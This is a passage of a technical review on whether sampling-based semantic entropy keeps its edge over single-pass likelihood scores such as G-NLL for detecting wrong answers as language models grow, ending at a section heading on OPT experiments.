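# Does sampling-based semantic uncertainty lose its advantage over likelihood scores as language models grow?

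## Two ways to score an answer's uncertainty, and how to compare them across model sizes

Uncertainty estimation for large language models assigns a score to each answer, such that answers with high scores are wrong more often than answers with low ones. These scores are needed because a model writes false answers as fluently as true ones. A system with a usable score can withhold a doubtful answer, pass it to a person, or look up the facts before answering.

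Many uncertainty scores for question answering are one of two types. A *single-pass score* uses one generated answer and the probabilities the model gave its tokens. A *sampling-based score* uses several answers to the same question and measures how much they disagree. Sampling takes several times as much compute, and researchers have mostly treated it as the stronger method. It is less clear whether it stays stronger as models grow or helps mainly with small ones.

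### From token probabilities to G-NLL

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question $x$ and whatever it has already written. The *sequence likelihood* of an answer $y$ with $T$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of those tokens:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

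The negative logarithm of the answer's probability, $-\log p(y\mid x)$, is an uncertainty score. It is zero when the model gives the answer probability 1 and grows as the answer gets less probable.

Length distorts this score, because each additional token multiplies the likelihood by a number below one. A two-token answer with token probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has a likelihood of 0.72 and a score of 0.33 (using natural logarithms throughout). A ten-token answer with a probability of 0.9 at every step has a likelihood of 0.35 and a score of 1.05, so it looks far more uncertain. *Length normalisation* divides the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, which reverses the order, giving 0.16 for the short answer and 0.11 for the long one. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) interpret this division as assuming that uncertainty does not depend on length. They think this assumption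 roughly holds only in some cases, and they note that length normalisation has little theory behind it.

There remains the choice of which answer to score. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue for the most probable one. Nobody can find it exactly, because the number of candidate answers grows exponentially with length, so they approximate it by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. The result is *G-NLL*, the negative log-likelihood of the greedy answer without length normalisation:

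$$\text{G-NLL}(x)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\max_{y_t}\,p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

It needs one generation, has no settings to tune and comes out the same on every run.

### Entropy over wordings and entropy over meanings

Sampling-based scores try to capture the whole distribution of answers. The oldest of those that matter here is *predictive entropy*, the entropy of the model's distribution over word sequences. The full sum is out of reach, so researchers estimate it from $N$ sampled answers $y^1,\dots,y^N$:

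$$PE(x)=-\sum_{y}p(y\mid x)\log p(y\mid x)\;\approx\;-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y^{n}\mid x)$$

Predictive entropy is flawed because it treats different wordings of the same answer as different answers. Kuhn and colleagues show this with the question "What is the capital of France?" If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.4 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", predictive entropy is still 0.94, although answers with the same meaning now have a combined probability of 0.9. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before calculating the entropy lowers it to 0.33.

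G-NLL also can't distinguish these cases. If greedy decoding produces "Paris" with probability 0.5, the score is −log 0.5 = 0.69 whether the rest of the probability lies on "Rome" or on another way to write Paris. This is the intuitive argument for sampling, and it is much stronger when an answer has many phrasings than when it is a single word.

*Semantic entropy* is the entropy over meanings. To compute it, one first samples several answers, commonly ten. Next comes the grouping: two answers belong together if each entails the other, in the context of the question. (The context matters because "Paris" on its own asserts nothing.) Kuhn and colleagues leave this judgement to a small classifier that labels a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. They checked it against 300 generations labelled by hand and found it accurate on 92.7% for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions,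 and on 95.5% for CoQA, whose questions concern a supplied passage. The last step adds up the likelihoods within each group $c$ and takes the entropy over groups:

$$p(c\mid x)=\sum_{y\in c}p(y\mid x),\qquad SE(x)=-\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\log p(c\mid x)$$

Checking easy pairs by hand will not reveal every way the grouping can go wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a question about when a television service launched. Some samples gave the full date and others only the year. The algorithm treated these as different meanings and assigned high uncertainty, even though all the samples agreed on the answer.

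Papers also calculate "semantic entropy" in different ways, so their figures do not always measure the same quantity. Samples reveal only some of the possible meanings, so the sum above has to be estimated. Kuhn and colleagues average −log *p* over the groups they find. Farquhar and colleagues first rescale the group probabilities to add up to one, because length-normalised likelihoods can add up to more, and then apply the entropy formula. With groups at 0.9 and 0.1, as in the Paris case, the averaging formula as printed gives 1.20 and the rescaled one gives 0.33.

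*Discrete semantic entropy* uses the share of samples in each group instead of token probabilities. Ten answers that split seven, two and one have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.80. Ten answers that all agree have an entropy of zero. The discrete score works even when a provider hides the probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performs about as well as the full version. It is coarse, though, because ten samples allow only 42 combinations of group sizes and therefore at most 42 values.

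Simpler sampling-based measures are called *consistency scores*. One, described in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025), is the share of samples that match the most frequent answer. Another is the mean similarity over all pairs of samples, $\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}s(y^i,y^j)$, for $M$ samples and a similarity measure $s$. A third, in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025), measures how far the samples differ in meaning from the answer the user receives. This third score is more like a single-pass score because it concerns a particular answer rather than the question as a whole.

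All of these detect only some errors. Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random seed. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training data will repeat it in every sample, so the samples will agree. G-NLL has the same problem, because an answer that appears in every sample usually has a high likelihood too.

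A comparison across model sizes also has to hold temperature fixed, or it mixes the effect of size with the effect of temperature. Temperature sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before the model samples from them. In *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) observe that changing it in effect means using a different language model. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at a temperature of 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1.

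### AUROC and calibration

G-NLL, entropies and similarities have different units, so comparing them requires a measure that depends only on how each score ranks the answers. The usual one is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

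Suppose a model gives two wrong answers, with uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half a pair.

Calibration, unlike AUROC, measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time on the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. A model that reports 70% confidence on every question and gets 70% of them right has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, because identical scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Halving all of a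 calibrated model's confidence scores ruins its calibration but doesn't change its AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models and found that good calibration does not necessarily mean that right answers are ranked above wrong ones.

Kuhn and colleagues give another, practical reason to prefer AUROC for free-form answers. Checking calibration would require the total probability of every possible way to phrase the right answer, but a model provides only the probability of particular strings.

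### The edge of sampling

The quantity of interest can now have a definition. For a model $m$ and a fixed set of questions, the *edge of sampling* is

$$\text{Edge}(m)=\text{AUROC}_{\text{sampling}}(m)-\text{AUROC}_{\text{single-pass}}(m)$$

where the single-pass score is a likelihood score such as G-NLL. The hypothesis then becomes a prediction: within one family of models, the edge is positive at small sizes and falls towards zero as size rises. An edge that stays flat or widens counts against it. So does an edge that was never there at the small end, because then sampling had no advantage to lose.

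The restriction to one family matters because models of equal size can behave very differently. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested semantic entropy and a length-normalised token-probability score on two models of about 3 billion parameters, with 200 trivia questions each. On Llama-3.2-3B, the AUROCs were 0.691 for semantic entropy and 0.718 for the token-probability score, an edge of −0.03 for semantic entropy. On Qwen2.5-3B, they were 0.892 and 0.887, an edge of +0.01. The edge changed sign, and both scores did far better on the Qwen model. Neither edge is reliable, however, because the models got only 12 and 5 questions right, and the 95% interval for semantic entropy's AUROC on the Llama model ran from 0.50 to 0.86.

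The advantage of sampling also depends on which single-pass score it is compared with. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) proposes a score that combines the mean and maximum of the token-level entropies in a single answer. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, it performed statistically on par with multi-sample methods. G-NLL, another single-pass score, did poorly on the clinical questions in *Mind the Gap* (2025). Switching from a weak single-pass score to a strong one shrinks the advantage even when the model stays the same, so testing whether the advantage shrinks as models grow requires the same pair of scores at every size.

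### Beating predictive entropy saves no compute

Much of the evidence that readers apply to this hypothesis comes from comparisons of semantic entropy with predictive entropy, which also requires samples. When semantic entropy does better, the result shows that grouping the samples by meaning helps, but not that the samples were worth drawing. Testing that requires comparing semantic entropy with a likelihood score from a single pass, which takes much less compute. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that semantic entropy with ten samples takes ten times the generation compute, plus entailment calls that grow with the square of the number of samples.

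The main baselines in Kuhn and colleagues' paper all draw samples: predictive entropy with and without length normalisation, word overlap between samples, and P(True), which shows the model a set of its own sampled answers and asks whether a proposed answer is true. The "naive entropy" in Farquhar and colleagues' paper is also computed over samples. Their only baseline that uses a single answer's internal state is a classifier trained on labelled examples. Aichberger and colleagues list both papers among those that omit single-sequence baselines.

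The best-known claim about size comes from Kuhn and colleagues, who report that semantic entropy's lead grows with the model. They measured that lead over other sampling methods, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the hypothesis. If predictive entropy fell behind both semantic entropy and G-NLL as models grew, semantic entropy's lead over predictive entropy could widen while its lead over G-NLL shrank.

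No author seems to have stated the hypothesis outright, and the nearest statements are weaker or concern something else. Farquhar and colleagues remark that P(True) seemed to improve with model size and might become more competitive for very capable models, but their version of P(True) also needs samples. In *Mind the Gap*, larger models tended to give more reliable uncertainty estimates, and the trend was less pronounced for semantic entropy, which already worked well on a 3-billion-parameter model. One would expect this pattern if scores that need less computation catch up as models grow, but the improvement was clearest for confidence that the models reported in words, which is not a likelihood score.

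### How the edge could shrink

Semantic uncertainty's advantage over likelihood scores is the difference between their AUROCs, both of which can change with model size. The advantage can shrink for reasons that have very different consequences for a user, for example because likelihood scores improve or because semantic uncertainty gets worse. Telling these apart requires both AUROCs at every model size.

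The hopeful possibility is that sampling loses its advantage because likelihood scores improve. If the AUROC of G-NLL rises from 0.65 to 0.80 while that of semantic entropy stays at 0.80, a user of the large model can skip sampling with no loss in AUROC. Tao and colleagues offer some evidence that likelihood scores improve with model size. In the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, a length-normalised likelihood score had higher AUROC on the larger models, and was often close to chance on the 0.6 and 1.7 billion models. However, their questions were multiple-choice, where paraphrase hardly arises. They also left out sampling methods as too computationally demanding, so the study can't show whether the advantage of sampling shrinks.

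Sampling could also get worse as models grow, because larger models spread their probability less widely. *REAL Sampling* (2024) compared models from the Pythia family on Wikipedia text and found that the 70-million-parameter model had a higher next-token entropy than the 6.9-billion one in 90.2% of contexts. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found lower uncertainty estimates at larger scales. A lower average doesn't reduce AUROC if the scores keep the same order, but AUROC falls when samples agree on wrong answers as well as right ones. If a meaning has a probability of 0.95, ten samples will all express it about 60% of the time, and discrete semantic entropy is then zero, as it would be for a meaning with a probability of 0.999. The rescaled estimator of Farquhar and colleagues also returns zero whenever there is only one group. Likelihoods still differ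 between those two cases, at least where the wording is short and fixed.

Samples can also fail in the opposite direction, by making a model look less certain than it is. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5-mini had lower AUROC than three open models on some methods. One explanation the paper offers is that its samples vary more in wording while meaning much the same. Scores based on surface similarity would count that variation as uncertainty. In either case, dropping sampling saves money, but the large model's errors are no easier to detect.

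The remaining possibility is that the AUROCs of both scores approach a ceiling, which need not be near 1. Neither kind of score can detect errors that a model makes with high probability and repeats in every sample. If such errors make up a growing share of a large model's mistakes, both AUROCs will level off at about the same value. Tao and colleagues found that gains flattened in the Qwen3 family, with the 8-billion-parameter model competitive with much larger ones. But they tested only single-pass scores, so their results can't show whether sampling-based scores would have leveled off at the same value or a higher one.

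## What theory predicts when models grow

Sequence likelihood is a single probability, while semantic entropy compares the meanings of sampled outputs. Aichberger and colleagues derive both from the theory of proper scoring rules. Their derivation shows where the two scores differ, so we can use it to work out which changes in a growing model should make them more or less similar.

### Deriving both scores from scoring rules

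A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a probabilistic forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by stating the true distribution of outcomes. Under a proper rule, a forecaster who thinks rain has a 70% chance can't expect a lower penalty by announcing 90%.

In this application the outcomes are answers $y'$ generated by the language model itself, and the forecast comes from the "true" model, whose parameters nobody knows. Aichberger and colleagues therefore average over all possible parameter settings $\tilde w$, weighting each by its probability given the training data. With $p_w$ for the distribution of the model in use and $S$ for the penalty, the expected penalty splits into two terms:

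$$\underbrace{E_{\tilde w}E_{y'}\big[S(p_{\tilde w},y')\big]}_{\text{total uncertainty}}=\underbrace{E_{y'}\big[S(p_w,y')\big]}_{\text{entropy term}}+\underbrace{E_{\tilde w}E_{y'}\big[S(p_{\tilde w},y')-S(p_w,y')\big]}_{\text{divergence term}}$$

The entropy term measures how much the model's own answers vary. The divergence term measures uncertainty due to missing knowledge, by how far other models that also fit the training data would disagree with this one. Computing the divergence term would take a large collection of these other models, each with billions of parameters, so researchers usually use only the entropy term.

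The remainder depends on the penalty. The logarithmic score, the usual penalty in information theory, is $-\log p(y')$. Its entropy term is Shannon entropy, which is predictive entropy when the distribution is over wordings and semantic entropy when it is over meanings.

The zero-one score charges nothing if $y'$ is the most probable sequence $y^*$ and 1 if it is anything else. Its entropy term is

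$$1-p(y^*\mid x)$$

and $-\log p(y^*\mid x)$ ranks questions in the same order. Greedy decoding approximates $y^*$, and the result is G-NLL. Information theorists call $-\log p(y^*\mid x)$ the min-entropy, and it never exceeds predictive entropy.

The zero-one score can also be applied to meanings, where it equals $1-p(c^*\mid x)$, with $c^*$ the most probable meaning. Aichberger and colleagues call $p(c^*\mid x)$ the maximum cluster probability. They leave it for future work because estimating it requires several samples and so takes no less computation than semantic entropy.

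For detecting errors, though, this untested measure is arguably the one to aim for. If a model's probabilities over meanings were calibrated, an answer with meaning $c$ would be wrong with probability $1-p(c\mid x)$, and no other function of those probabilities could rank answers better. Semantic entropy falls short of this ideal because it also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. If one meaning has probability 0.6 and nine others share the remaining 0.4 equally, the entropy is 1.55, while an even split between two meanings has an entropy of only 0.69. The first case therefore ranks as more doubtful, although its top answer is more likely to be right. G-NLL falls short because it depends on how the answer is worded.

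Both scores leave out the divergence term, so neither can detect errors that a model makes with high probability. The derivation gives no reason to expect this to improve as models grow.

### How many samples each quantity needs

The case for G-NLL also depends on how hard it is to estimate the maximum log-likelihood and the entropy over sequences. Aichberger and colleagues prove a bound for each.

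For the maximum, consider all sequences whose log-probability is within $\epsilon$ of the best one. Let $P_\epsilon$ be their total probability under the model and $Q_\epsilon$ their total probability under the sampling procedure, which may differ from the model if, say, it uses a lower temperature. Let $C_\epsilon=P_\epsilon/Q_\epsilon$. The best of $N$ samples is then within $\epsilon$ of the true maximum, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

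$$N\ge\frac{C_\epsilon}{P_\epsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

The reasoning is short. The estimate fails only if every sample misses the near-best set, and this happens with probability $(1-Q_\epsilon)^N$.

For the entropy, suppose all log-probabilities lie between $a$ and $b$, and the ratio of model probability to sampling probability is at most $C$. The estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true entropy, again with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

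$$N\ge\frac{(b-a)^2C^2}{2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}$$

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded quantities can stray from its expected value.

For example, when samples come from the model itself, $C_\epsilon$ and $C$ are both 1. With $\epsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.05$, six samples are enough to estimate the maximum if the near-best sequences hold half of the probability. The entropy bound requires 738 samples if log-probabilities span 10 units.

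As a model's distribution sharpens, $P_\epsilon$ rises and the maximum becomes easier to find. Once the near-best set holds 95% of the probability, a single sample has a 95% chance of landing in it. The entropy bound doesn't improve in the same way, because $b-a$ depends on the least probable sequences, which may be as improbable as before.

This favours likelihood in large models, but less than it seems to. Both bounds give a sufficient number of samples, and the number actually needed may be far lower than 738, because Hoeffding's inequality assumes the worst-case spread of log-probabilities. The second bound also applies to entropy over sequences rather than meanings. A question may have thousands of possible wordings but only two or three plausible meanings, and ten samples can give a fair estimate of how probability is divided among so few meanings. The bounds therefore support G-NLL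 over predictive entropy but provide little evidence about semantic entropy.

The simulation in the same paper has similar limits. It uses vocabularies of 20 or 100 tokens and sequences of two to four tokens, few enough to list every sequence and compute the entropy and the maximum sequence probability exactly. For the main version, which has 20 tokens and four steps, Aichberger and colleagues drew 2,000 random distributions. Entropy estimates varied widely with a few samples and still varied substantially with more. Greedy decoding usually came close to the true maximum. In further runs it missed the maximum in only one setting, where beam search found it by keeping the two best partial answers at each step instead of one. The paper is inconsistent about temperature. According to the text, low temperature increases the variance of the entropy estimate, but according to a figure caption,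 it reduces the variance and adds bias.

The simulated distributions are very different from those of a confident model. In the 20-token version, two tokens share about 85% of the probability at each step, so the leading token averages around 0.5 and the most likely four-token sequence has a probability of roughly 0.06. Greedy decoding evidently still works when the model is this uncertain. The simulation doesn't test whether entropy estimates stay so poor when the model is nearly certain.

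On real questions, how well likelihood detects errors depends on which answer is scored. On TriviaQA, the likelihood of the greedy answer detected errors clearly better than that of one randomly sampled answer, and only slightly worse than that of the answer found by beam search.

### How likelihood goes wrong, and how size could repair it

Any answer $y$ with meaning $c$ has a probability equal to the probability of the meaning times the probability of that wording given the meaning. Taking logarithms gives

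$$-\log p(y\mid x)=-\log p(c\mid x)\;-\;\log p(y\mid c,x)$$

The first part is about what the answer asserts, and the second is only about its wording. The second part is zero when every meaning has exactly one wording.

The simplest such case has two meanings with one wording each. If the more probable one has probability $p$, the likelihood score is $-\log p$ and semantic entropy is $-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$. Both fall steadily as $p$ rises from 0.5 to 1, so they rank questions identically and have the same AUROC. Sampling adds computation and noise, because it uses counts to estimate a probability that the model already outputs.

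Extra wordings break this agreement, as a comparison of the earlier Paris question (A) with a second question (B) shows:

| | Answers and probabilities | Negative log-likelihood | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A, small model | "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4, "London" 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Question B | two rival answers, 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Question A, larger model | "Paris" 0.88, "It's Paris" 0.02, "London" 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

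On question A the small model gives Paris a total probability of 0.9, and on question B it gives its best answer 0.6. Semantic entropy correctly ranks B as more doubtful, but likelihood ranks A as more doubtful because A's probability is split between two ways of writing the same answer. Of A's likelihood score of 0.69, 0.11 comes from doubt about the meaning and 0.59 from the wording (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

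Now suppose a larger model puts nearly all of Paris's probability on one phrasing. Its confidence in Paris is still 0.9, so semantic entropy stays at 0.33, but the likelihood score falls to 0.13, which corrects the ranking. This is the most direct way sampling's advantage could shrink because likelihood scores improve rather than because sampling gets worse.

Likelihood predicts correctness less well when the wording part varies between questions for reasons unrelated to correctness. If the wording part added 0.59 to every question's score, the order of the questions would stay the same, and so would AUROC. A larger model's likelihood score could therefore improve even if the wording part stayed as large on average, as long as it varied less between questions.

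The same mechanism makes a prediction about predictive entropy, which splits in the same way:

$$H(Y)=H(C)+H(Y\mid C)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy over wordings, $H(C)$ the entropy over meanings, and $H(Y\mid C)$ the average entropy over wordings once the meaning is fixed. For question A on the small model, 0.94 splits into 0.33 and 0.62, again with rounding. If larger models concentrate on one phrasing, $H(Y\mid C)$ shrinks and predictive entropy should also catch up with semantic entropy. Kuhn and colleagues reported a growing lead for semantic entropy, which is evidence against wording having become more uniform in the models they tested.

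The two scores also converge as the distribution over meanings sharpens. When the top probability is 0.6, as in the example with nine rivals, a question can have higher semantic entropy than any question with only two possible answers. A top probability of 0.95 with nine equal rivals gives the same entropy as 0.91 with a single rival, and 0.99 with nine gives the same entropy as 0.985 with one. Near certainty, the division of the remaining probability hardly affects the ranking, and the two scores can disagree only about questions with nearly equal top probabilities.

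### Ties when every sample agrees

That argument assumes exact probabilities, which ten samples can't provide. All ten samples have the same meaning 60% of the time when the top meaning has a probability of 0.95, and 90% of the time when its probability is 0.99. A more confident model therefore leaves more questions tied at a discrete semantic entropy of zero.

Ties do little harm if nearly all the tied answers are right. Let $t_r$ be the share of right answers for which the samples all agree, and $t_w$ the same share for wrong answers. For a score that registers only whether the samples agree,

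$$\text{AUROC}=\frac12+\frac{t_r-t_w}{2}$$

Suppose every right answer has a probability of 0.99, every wrong one has a probability of 0.95, and each answer has only one wording. Likelihood separates them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The samples all agree on 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, so agreement gives an AUROC of 0.65. Even a perfect ranking of the questions on which samples disagree would raise the AUROC only to 0.67. Real models' right and wrong answers don't separate this neatly, but the example shows that sampling can discard information that the likelihood contains.

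Drawing more samples helps slowly. When the most likely meaning has a probability of 0.95, it takes 14 samples to have an even chance of seeing at least one answer with a different meaning. When the probability is 0.99, it takes 69. The number of samples needed to keep sampling informative therefore rises as the model becomes more confident.

The tie comes from how researchers estimate semantic entropy. When all the sampled answers fall into one group, the discrete and rescaled versions return zero. The averaging formula of Kuhn and colleagues instead returns the negative log of the group's total likelihood, which still differs from question to question. It is then a likelihood score itself, based on the summed probabilities of a few sampled wordings.

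In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked specifically at questions on which all samples had the same meaning. Their method groups samples as semantic entropy does but replaces probabilities with *logits*, the raw scores from which a model computes its token probabilities. Converting logits to probabilities discards their overall size, and they argue that this size reflects how much relevant training the model has had. In effect, they are trying to recover some of the missing divergence term. To score a group, they average the negative logits over the tokens of each answer, add up these averages, and divide by the number of samples.

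The tests used Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B on TriviaQA and on CSQA, a Chinese question set. When all sampled answers to a question had the same meaning, semantic entropy was constant, so its AUROC on those questions was exactly 50% for both models on both datasets. The energy score's AUROC on the same questions was 66.7% on CSQA and 62.1% on TriviaQA for Qwen, and 58.9% on CSQA and 65.8% on TriviaQA for ERNIE. Over all questions, its advantage over semantic entropy was smaller, between 2.8 and 5.9 points.

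Ma and colleagues found that close to half of unanimous answers were wrong in some datasets. Their precision figures allow a rough breakdown, because the area under the precision-recall curve for a constant score equals the share of positive cases. If right answers are the positive cases, 44% of the Qwen model's unanimous answers were wrong on CSQA and 25% on TriviaQA, compared with 23% and 14% for ERNIE. A calibrated model could hardly be wrong on 44% of its unanimous answers, because a meaning with a probability of 0.56 would seldom appear in every sample.

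So ties matter in practice, and the tied cases still contain some information. But an AUROC of 59–67% is weak, and the energy score needs the same samples as semantic entropy. Ma and colleagues compared it only with semantic entropy. Testing this hypothesis also requires comparing the energy score with G-NLL, which might do as well on these questions with a fraction of the compute.

Ou and colleagues report a suggestive result for a much larger model. They scored each question by the number of distinct meanings among the samples. On TriviaQA, this score had an AUROC of 75.7% for Qwen3-4B but only 57.2% for DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest model they tested. If DeepSeek-V3's samples showed either full agreement or a simple split on most questions, the formula above implies that they agreed on right answers only about 14 percentage points more often than on wrong ones. But the models come from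 different families, and the order was reversed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the AUROC was 69.0% for DeepSeek-V3 and 51.6% for Qwen3-4B. The experiments also include no likelihood scores for DeepSeek-V3.

### Beam search as a partial remedy

When answers are short, random sampling wastes many of its samples on duplicates. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* reports that 30–50% of samples for short answers exactly repeated an earlier one. The paper drew ten samples per question from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model on 2,000 TriviaQA questions.

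Repeated answers are useful because a consistency score estimates an answer's probability from its frequency, but sampling is an inefficient way to get a number that the model outputs directly. The paper illustrates this with a question about the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. Five random samples all give "Canberra", so agreement is perfect, but the model assigns "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and the correct answer, Melbourne, 0.07.

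The proposed remedy is to collect alternatives by beam search, which always returns distinct answers, and to weight them by probability. For $M$ beam answers $b^1,\dots,b^M$, a delivered answer $y^*$ and a similarity measure $s$, the score is

$$\hat U=\sum_{i=1}^{M}w_i\big(1-s(b^i,y^*)\big),\qquad w_i=\frac{p(b^i\mid x)}{\sum_j p(b^j\mid x)}$$

This estimate has no random error but ignores every answer outside the beam. Its error is $(1-m)\,|\Delta|$, where $m$ is the total probability of the beam answers and $\Delta$ is the difference in average dissimilarity between answers inside and outside the beam. Random sampling has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt M$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the dissimilarity. Beam search is more accurate whenever

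$$(1-m)\,|\Delta|<\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt M}$$

From this the paper derives a simpler rule: beam search does better if $m>1-\frac{1}{2\sqrt M}$. The threshold is 0.842 for ten answers. In the paper's test with Gemma, 22.7% of questions met this condition, including 40.9% of those with two-token answers and 2.2% of those with the longest answers.

The simpler rule sets its threshold slightly too low because it replaces $\sigma$ with its largest possible value, 0.5, and $\sigma$ is much smaller when a model is confident. Suppose the beam holds 0.9 of the probability, all with the same meaning, and the remaining 0.1 has a completely different meaning. Beam search then has an error of 0.100 and random sampling a typical error of 0.095, so random sampling is more accurate even though 0.9 exceeds the rule's threshold of 0.842. A threshold that holds for every distribution is $M/(M+1)$, or 0.909 for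 ten answers. Fewer than 22.7% of questions can meet it. Beam search may still be more accurate below either threshold, and the paper reports that it consistently improved on random sampling in experiments on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

If distributions sharpen as models grow, a beam search captures more of the probability. If random samples also become less informative, some of that loss may come from how researchers draw the alternative answers. The advantage over G-NLL could then shrink with ten random samples but not with ten weighted beam answers. The beam score needs token probabilities, so it can't be used on black-box models as some sampling methods can, and it needs several candidate answers, so it takes more compute than G-NLL.

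### Longer answers push the other way

The arguments so far favour likelihood scores when answers are short and their wording is nearly fixed. Larger models can also write longer and freer answers, and the part of the likelihood that depends on wording grows with length.

Suppose a model always gives the same answer, but its sentence has four places where it is equally likely to use either of two phrasings. There are then 16 equally probable sentences, each with a negative log-likelihood of log 16, or 2.77. With two such places, the score is 1.39. The difference of 1.39 is unrelated to correctness, yet it is as large as the difference between a meaning with probability 1 and one with probability 0.25. Semantic entropy is zero in both cases, provided that the variants are all grouped as equivalent.

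Length normalisation would reduce the problem, but it would also average the few tokens that carry the fact with many that don't. In experiments by Aichberger and colleagues, both likelihood and entropy did worse on full sentences than on short phrases.

The sharpest reversal comes from Ou and colleagues, who asked the same models to answer either directly or after writing out a chain of reasoning. The AUROCs for Qwen3-4B were:

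| Question set | Score | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Sequence likelihood | 84.7% | 65.4% |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 75.3% | 86.2% |
| GSM8K | Sequence likelihood | 61.0% | 66.4% |
| GSM8K | Semantic entropy | 51.1% | 73.5% |

On TriviaQA, the advantage of sampling over likelihood went from −9 points to +21 with the same model, a larger change than most accounts of model size would predict. On GSM8K, likelihood performed slightly better with reasoning, so a long output doesn't always harm it. Semantic entropy improved far more, and its advantage over likelihood went from negative to positive there too.

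Variation in wording is probably only part of the explanation. Ou and colleagues suggest that chains of reasoning give sampling methods more to compare, because several attempts at a problem can reason differently and reach different answers, a disagreement that a single attempt can't show. Averaged over models and tasks, their ranking measures improved by 16.3% for sampling-based methods and 9.5% for single-pass ones.

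If people use small models for short answers and large ones for explanations and reasoning, the advantage of semantic uncertainty could grow with model size in practice even if it shrank in every short-answer test. The difference in tasks would cause this growth, so an experiment that fixes the length and format of answers would not detect it.

### Whether distributions sharpen with size

Likelihood scores should improve and ties should become more common only if larger models have sharper distributions. *REAL Sampling* found lower next-token entropy in the larger Pythia model, but it tested base models continuing Wikipedia articles, which leave open many choices that a factual question doesn't.

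More recent evidence comes from question answering. Ou and colleagues found that uncertainty fell with model size for all the methods they evaluated and every model whose internal probabilities they could read, and they propose an empirical scaling law. Their main comparison has two sizes in each of two families, Qwen3 at 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 at 1 and 3 billion. This supports the direction of the trend among small models, but it is weak evidence for a scaling law or for extending the trend to models a hundred times larger.

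In theory, a model's predictions should sharpen somewhat as it grows. Pretraining lowers a model's average $-\log p$ on human text. For a calibrated model, that average equals its average entropy, so as the training loss falls with size, entropy must fall too.

But the same reasoning limits how much of the output distribution can sharpen. If half of all writers write "Paris" and half write "It's Paris", the model with the lowest loss gives each a probability of one half. A larger base model should therefore become surer that the capital is Paris, which lowers $H(C)$, but it should still reproduce the human variety of phrasings, so $H(Y\mid C)$ need not fall. Semantic uncertainty's advantage would then shrink because samples tie more often, which is less welcome than if it shrank because the likelihood scores improved.

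Lower average uncertainty could come from more uniform wording, more knowledge, or more confidence in false answers. Telling these causes apart would require separate estimates of $H(C)$ and $H(Y\mid C)$ at each model size, for both right and wrong answers.

If wording becomes more uniform in larger models, the cause probably lies outside pretraining. Worked examples in a prompt could make it more uniform if larger models copy the examples' format more faithfully. Instruction tuning could also do so, because it tends to narrow the range of phrasings a model uses.

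## Experiments that vary size within a model family

Theory does not settle whether the advantage of semantic uncertainty shrinks or grows with model size, and the most direct test is to compare several sizes of one model family. The best-known experiment of this type did not include a likelihood score for a single answer, but two studies of Llama models report both semantic uncertainty and likelihood scores at every size.

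### OPT from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters

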